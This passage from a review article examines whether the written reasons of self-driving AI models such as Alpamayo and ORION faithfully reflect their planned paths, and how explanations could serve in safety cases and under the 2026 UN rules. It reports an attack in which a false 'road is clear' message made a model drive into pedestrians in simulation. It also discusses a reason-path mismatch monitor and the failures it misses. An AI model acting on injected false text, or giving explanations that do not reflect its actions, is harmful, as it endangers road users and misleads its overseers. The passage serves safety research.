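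Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase 425 objects named in the written reasons of AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. They removed each object, along with its shadows and reflections, from every camera view in which it appeared. The new reasons no longer mentioned the erased objects, which shows that the reasons depend on the images. However, the new paths did not always match the new reasons. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's original reason described nudging right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the new reason described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but no rate.

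Erasing the truck can change both the written reason and the path even if the path doesn't depend on the reason, because the images feed into both. To find out whether the path follows the text or the scene, the researcher has to make the two disagree.

Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on the road in CARLA and repeatedly inserted a message that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without the message, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time.

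| Obstacle | Crashes with the false message |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The false text overrode the images for the pedestrians, but not for the stopped car. Each obstacle was tested in only four drives, in a simulator unfamiliar to the model, so the crash rates may not carry over to real roads. They do show a drawback of reasons that influence driving, because if the model itself wrongly writes that the road is clear, that mistake can contribute to a crash. ORION is less exposed to this danger because the meaning of its text has so little effect on its driving, but that also makes the text a poor explanation.

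### Comparing the reason with the path during a drive

Even if the reason doesn't control the path, a mismatch between the two might be a useful warning. Yu and colleagues built a monitor to check for these mismatches. To test it, they collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in scenes reconstructed from real drives.

Annotators first checked the reasons and rejected 50, mostly for relying on something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Yu and colleagues tested the monitor only on the remaining 100 pairs. The annotators judged that the path matched the reason in 74 of these and not in the other 26.

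The monitor passes the reason and the path to another AI model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. Coordinates measured from the car's starting direction were misleading on bends. In one case the written reason was to nudge left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right because the road curved that way. Relative to its lane, the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as the reason stated. Adding positions relative to the lane improved the results with all four AI judges. With the best judge, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs.

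Road curvature may also have affected the results of Manalu and colleagues, who compared the stated direction, left or right, with the side on which the planned path ended. The two agreed in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, no better than chance. If they measured the side from the car's starting direction, a small nudge to the left on a road bending right would count as a contradiction, and the true agreement could be considerably higher.

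#### Mismatches as a safety warning

Of the 100 pairs with reliable reasons, 9 had unsafe paths, and 7 of those paths did not match their reasons. The best monitor flagged all 7, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign of an unsafe path, though with many false alarms.

The monitor is unlikely to catch a mistake that affects both the reason and the path. If the network misses a pedestrian, it may write that the road is clear and plan to drive on. The reason and path would then agree, even though the car would hit the pedestrian. People also had to remove unreliable reasons before the test, and a car on the road could not depend on them to do this. Of the 50 pairs they removed, 8 had unsafe paths.

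Speed is also a problem, because Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second. The one AI judge that could nearly keep up wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. Another took 3.75 seconds per check, enough time for the model to make about 37 more plans. Yu and colleagues suggest that not every plan may need checking, since successive plans overlap.

#### High agreement without influence

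Comparing ORION with Alpamayo 1.5 shows most clearly that a match between a model's stated reasons and its motion is not evidence that the reasons influenced the motion. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether each model's stated intention to speed up, slow down or keep its speed matched its planned motion. ORION's agreement was between 74 and 100 per cent in every type of scene and at every distance, while Alpamayo 1.5's fell as low as 13 per cent, on the approach to a stopped car. Yet when the reasons were replaced, only Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the new ones.

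Much of its disagreement came from timing, because the car slowed early and was already crawling while the text still called for slowing down. ORION's text and path probably agreed so well because both responded to the same images.

### Has training strengthened the link?

The best evidence that RL made the path more responsive to the text comes from comparing two Alpamayo models. A decision taken from another scene moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.48 metres, but moved the released Alpamayo-R1's by only 0.07 metres. In CARLA, Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1, which they attribute to Alpamayo 1.5's RL stage. Manalu and colleagues treat RL as the only difference between the two models, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language network and more training data. Any of these changes could have made the path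 more responsive to the text. Even if RL was responsible, it rewarded more than agreement between the text and the path.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 driving samples to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after RL. RL often made the path more accurate even when the written reason had not changed or had become worse, so a more accurate path is not evidence of better reasoning.

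They then trained a planner of their own, first by imitation and then by RL, with a reward for consistent reasoning. The planner describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and plans a path. A second network, Pinocchio, estimates the probability $c(u,v)$ that two of these parts, $u$ and $v$, are consistent. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward is

$$r = -\text{ADE}(\tau, \tau^*) + \sum_{(u,v)} \log c(u,v),$$

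where $\text{ADE}$ is the average distance between the planned path and the expert's path $\tau^*$. The sum covers five pairs, including the images with the scene description and the justification with the path.

On held-out recordings from Germany, 61.4 per cent of this planner's outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4 per cent after RL for path accuracy alone. Its path error was slightly larger, at 4.32 metres against 4.17. Google's Gemini model supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and also scored the final outputs, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's standards. Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary for a causal link but doesn't establish one, because a planner can write a consistent account without using it to compute its path.

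They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. Their planner's written reason and path both responded properly in 7.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. These are about five and three scenes, too few to show a reliable difference. Like object removal, this test changes images that feed into both the reason and the path.

Rewarding agreement may also make a model worse at reasoning about cause and effect. On questions of this kind about driving scenes, Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 had an accuracy of 36.9 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from the family Alpamayo was built on. They suspect that the agreement reward ties the model's reasoning to familiar manoeuvres. However, Alpamayo scored below the 45.8 per cent expected from random guessing, so part of the loss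 probably comes from answers in the wrong format or a habit of giving the same answer. They did not test their explanation by retraining the model with a different reward.

No result so far shows that a particular training method strengthened the causal link between reason and path. To show that, researchers would have to train two copies of the same imitation-trained model by RL, with the agreement reward as the only difference. They could then replace the reasons in both. If the reward strengthens the link, reversing the decision in the reason should move the path further in the rewarded copy than in the other, while paraphrasing the reason should still make little difference.

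## Can explanations support a safety case?

Before engineers can put a learned driving policy on public roads, they have to convince regulators that it is safe enough. They increasingly do this with a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Masks, saliency maps and written reasons could all contribute evidence, but they support some claims much better than others.

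A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this car does not endanger pedestrians", and supports it with evidence in the form of test results, analyses and records. It also includes an argument for why the evidence justifies the claim and under which assumptions. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), this argument has to show how each document contributes to the absence of unreasonable risk.

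### "The agent yields to crossing pedestrians"

This claim is too vague to test, so engineers first have to state the conditions, for example city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h. They then divide it into smaller claims. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a perception component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. At 50 km/h the car covers that distance in 3.6 seconds. For an RL agent that drives directly from sensor data, the smaller claims could be:

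- the latent state contains the pedestrian's position when the car is 50 metres away;
- the pedestrian's presence makes the agent slow down;
- the car gives way in time under all the stated conditions.

Suppose engineers stage 1,000 crossings in CARLA, each with one pedestrian, and get the following invented results.

| Evidence | Result | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded mask | Pedestrian in the right place at 50 metres in 970 crossings | The latent state contained the position in these crossings | Whether the policy used it, and whether the agent or the decoder failed in the other 30 |
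| Saliency map | Pedestrian strongly highlighted in 900 crossings | A reason to suspect that the policy responds to the pedestrian | Whether the car would act differently without the pedestrian |
| Intervention: the same crossings without the pedestrian | Car no longer slows in 940 crossings, still slows in 60 | The pedestrian causes the slowing in most crossings | What the car slows for in the other 60 |
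| Closed-loop test | Car gives way in all 1,000 crossings | Direct evidence for the main claim | Rare failures and untested conditions |

Only the closed-loop test measures whether the car gives way. The other results help engineers judge whether its success will carry over to crossings they have not tested. In the 60 crossings where the car slows with no pedestrian in view, it may be responding to the painted stripes. If so, it would do well at marked crossings but might not slow for someone who steps out between parked cars. The closed-loop test could not have revealed this, because the car passed every time. The engineers can stage crossings without stripes and, if the car fails, retrain the agent or limit the safety claim to marked crossings.

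The saliency map adds the least to this branch. It may have given the engineers the idea of removing the pedestrian, but once they have measured the effect of doing so, they no longer need the map as evidence.

### How little an error-free test proves

Chen and colleagues measured their masks over 10,000 frames. If the frames are consecutive and 0.1 seconds apart, they cover only 1,000 seconds of driving, or less than 17 minutes.

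Suppose a system makes no serious error in any of these frames. If its true error rate is $p$ per frame and the frames are independent, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

The test is therefore still compatible with one error in every 3,333 frames, or one every five to six minutes.

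Treating the frames as independent is also generous, since two images a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. It may be more realistic to think of the drive as 17 one-minute situations, such as a quiet street or a busy junction. If the system handled all 17 correctly, the same calculation gives

$$(1-q)^{17} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.16,$$

so it could still fail in up to 16 per cent of such situations.

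The 1,000 invented crossings have the same limitation. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a car that meets 20 crossing pedestrians a day could fail to yield about once every 17 days. To support a target of one failure in a million crossings, engineers would need about three million crossings without a failure. They could run these in a simulator, but they would then also have to argue in the safety case that simulated pedestrians behave enough like real ones.

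Small samples cause problems even when a system is allowed to fail fairly often. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt the AMLAS guidance to RL and demonstrate it on a simulated wheeled vehicle. The vehicle has to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10 per cent, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It reached the goal in 60.8 per cent of 500 random trials, and they accept this as meeting the requirement. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56.5 to 65.1 per cent, so the true rate could easily be below 60. They also compare the average time in unsafe zones, 15.51 steps, with the limit of 20, but many individual missions could exceed the limit even when the average is below it.

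### Using explanations to choose the tests

Engineers could use explanations to choose tests where failures are likely, instead of testing at random. Imrie and colleagues show how much the choice of tests can matter. Their vehicle would have passed on the random trials alone, but in another 250 trials, where it started only 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, above the limit. Its success rate also fell to 57.6 per cent, but a drop this small could be due to chance. They conclude that the vehicle does not meet its requirements in this situation and advise revising the training and test plans.

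The starting positions in this example came from a verification plan, not from an explanation of the policy. An explanation could suggest similar tests, though. Suppose a parked van partly hides the pedestrian in one of every 2,000 crossings, and the agent fails to yield in a fifth of these cases. It then fails in one of every 10,000 crossings overall. The probability that 1,000 random crossings include at least one such failure is

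$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095.$$

If an engineer notices that masks often lose pedestrians behind vans and stages 100 such crossings, about 20 should end in failure.

The failure rate in these staged crossings is much higher than on the road, so the engineer has to weight it by how often the situation occurs:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_k P(k)\, P(\text{failure} \mid k),$$

where $k$ stands for each kind of crossing. Hidden pedestrians contribute $\frac{1}{2000} \times 0.2$, or one failure in 10,000 crossings. The sum also has to include all the crossings in which nobody suspects a problem. Explanations provide no bound for those, so engineers still need random tests.

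An explanation can be useful for choosing tests even if it is sometimes unfaithful. If an engineer runs 100 simulated crossings because the masks omit pedestrians, and the cause is only a poor decoder, those tests were wasted. An unfaithful explanation does more harm as evidence in the safety case, because it can support a false claim about the car.

### What the rules ask for

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. A UN Regulation is binding in the places that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A Global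 Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether and how to put it into law.

Under both texts, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this with a safety case and a safety management system, the company's procedures for managing risk. UN News (2026) reports that the management system must be audited. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

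Manufacturers therefore have considerable freedom in choosing their evidence, and could include explanations of the policy. But Inside Global Tech's outline of the key provisions contains no duty to explain why a neural network chose an action. Under a British proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the standard of a competent and careful driver. This explanation concerns the company's reasoning about safety, and a manufacturer could provide it without interpreting the network.

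The rules also require cars to record data. Chen and Hynd (2025) describe the planned recorder in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, their advice to the British government. It keeps a timestamped log of whether the automated system was in control, began an emergency manoeuvre, asked a person to take over, or detected a collision or severe fault. Such an event also triggers more detailed recording. Ordinary crash recorders typically respond only to impacts severe enough to set off the airbags, so they can miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an April 2026 correction to the draft rules made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after it, and the forum changed the recording specifications again before adoption.

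#### Standards and guidance

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a perception system works as designed but does not recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), includes safety-related properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to build a convincing safety claim. Manufacturers could therefore use explanations as evidence, but this scope does not require them to provide any.

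*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) credits UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, with attaching measurements called safety performance indicators to parts of the safety case. For the pedestrian claim, an indicator might be how often the car brakes late at crossings. If the number rises above a set limit after release, the manufacturer has to reconsider the claim. Such an indicator measures what the car does and requires no explanation of the network.

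AMLAS mentions explanations directly, but as advice rather than a requirement. Hawkins and colleagues use "shall" for required steps, and notes and examples to clarify them. The required steps include keeping a development log that justifies the key training decisions and a verification log that documents the testing strategy. Hawkins and colleagues discuss interpretability in a note, where they suggest that experts may need to evaluate a system's explanations. Their example is a medical system that draws a map of a patient's retina before diagnosing disease. Testers can check that people understand the map by showing it to them without the diagnosis.

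Engineers could test bird's-eye masks the same way, by showing people a mask without the car's action and asking what is on the road. This would show whether people can read the masks, but not whether the policy uses them.

AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. In the version for RL, Imrie and colleagues note that RL agents' decisions are hard to understand or justify, but none of their six stages includes explaining the policy. Two of the records they require would still help trace a fault. The development log must include the reward function, where Jaeger and colleagues found the cause of Roach's habit of waiting at green lights. The log of erroneous behaviour must cover sequences of states, because an RL agent's mistake may begin many steps before a collision.

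Even good records are of limited use if approval authorities don't know how to assess them. A proposal to the UN forum, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that these authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI.

### Do explanations help people predict an agent?

A convincing heat map in a safety case may make an assessor trust the agent more. That is dangerous unless the map also helps the assessor predict when the agent will fail, so studies have to measure trust and the ability to predict failures separately.

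*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson et al., 2019) tested how well 124 people understood an RL agent playing a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the kinds of reward the agent expected, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. Saliency maps, the most common explanation for driving agents, did not significantly improve understanding on their own.

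In *Explainable Deep Learning Improves Human Mental Models of Self-Driving Cars*, Kenny and colleagues (2024) used a real car to test a method that explains a learned planner's behaviour by linking it to concepts people understand. They report that the explanations helped the human driver predict what the car would do. Evidence about prediction is closer to what a safety driver needs than a rating of trust, but this study concerns a driver who can take over, not an assessor deciding whether to approve the car.

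Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, surveyed 80 people about RL agents that control a car's speed in CARLA. They recorded where 20 people looked while driving in virtual reality and trained a network to predict this. They then used its predictions during RL to guide an agent's attention weights towards where people look. The survey participants watched videos of this agent and two others, including one trained by RL without the guidance. The participants ranked the videos by how easy the agent was to understand, how well it met their expectations, and how confident they felt about its safety and reliability.

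The guided agent received better average rankings, and Zhuang and colleagues conclude that human guidance can improve both interpretability and safety. The survey supports a narrower conclusion, because viewers did not have to predict what an agent would do next. The three videos also differed in driving as well as attention maps, so viewers may have preferred the better driver. Ranking first of three doesn't make an agent safe either. The guided agent failed about a third of left-turn tests in a town it had not trained in, although its 65 per cent success rate was far better than the other two agents' 33 and 23 per cent.

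Zhuang and colleagues also argue that an agent becomes more interpretable as its attention map comes closer to human attention. Training an agent's attention to resemble human gaze makes the map more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

A study could measure trust separately from the ability to predict failures by stopping each video before a critical moment and asking whether the car will brake in time. All participants would watch the same drives, but only half would see the explanations. Suppose the car fails in 20 of 100 drives. Participants without explanations predict 10 of these failures and rate their trust at 4 out of 7, while those with explanations predict 6 and rate their trust at 5. The explanations would then have increased trust but made people worse at predicting failures, and researchers who measured only trust would count this as a success.

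### Debugging, warnings, crashes and release

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews explanation methods and identifies five ways they can contribute to safe driving, including monitoring and validation. The evidence is much stronger for some uses than for others.

Explanations have been most useful for debugging. Rosynski and colleagues found two programming errors through chaotic saliency maps, and Chen and colleagues' masks suggested different faults behind two collisions. In the training town, Zhuang and colleagues' guided and unguided agents both succeeded at 71 per cent of left turns, but in their example scene the unguided agent's attention was on the pavement instead of the oncoming car. In a new town, the unguided agent's success rate fell by more than half, while the guided agent's fell only slightly. An engineer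 who had looked at the attention map after training would have had reason to suspect a problem before the second test. The map doesn't prove that attention to the pavement caused the failures, and success rates varied widely between training runs. In debugging, though, an engineer can check a suspicion by changing the scene or retraining the agent, so a mistaken one mostly just wastes time.

The signals tested so far, such as saliency statistics that predict collisions in recorded driving, are only moderately accurate, and warnings in a moving car have to be right far more often. At the rate Yu and colleagues' monitor flagged safe paths, a car driven by Alpamayo 1.5 would get about two false alarms every second. An engineer could require several alarms in a row before issuing a warning, but this would delay the warning, and a false alarm may well persist because successive plans are so similar.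 False alarms can also cause accidents if they make the car brake hard in traffic.

After a crash, investigators have more time. The recorder that Chen and Hynd describe is designed to show what happened and how the automated driving system responded. Its data can also show who was in control, which in Great Britain determines whether the company behind the system is legally liable. None of this requires explaining the policy. To find out why the policy acted as it did, investigators would need the exact version of the network and the inputs it received. They could then replay the seconds before the crash, decode a mask and remove objects one at a time.

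Anyone using a replay to explain a driving decision would first have to check that the replayed network chooses the action the car took. If it doesn't, the reason may be that the recorded images have lower quality than the originals, or that the agent carries a memory from before the recording began. Any explanation based on that replay would then describe a different decision.

Explanations are least convincing as an argument for release. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) distinguishes two safety arguments for systems that learn from data. One is that developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and the other is that dangerous outputs are rarer than a numerical target. Explanations can support the first argument. The engineers in the pedestrian example could document that they discovered the agent's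 response to painted stripes, retrained it and repeated the tests. The second argument requires failure counts from closed-loop tests and real driving, because even a faithful explanation of 1,000 decisions doesn't show how often the next million will be wrong. Small decision trees used as the driving policy are an exception, since engineers can check them directly.

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) wrote in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that automotive researchers had not yet rigorously explored the safety benefits of explanations for networks that drive directly from sensor data.

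A paper on AI for the UN forum, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that the manufacturer has to validate and assess again. Explanations should also be redone after retraining. Once the engineers have retrained the agent to stop relying on painted stripes, their old masks and intervention results describe the previous network.
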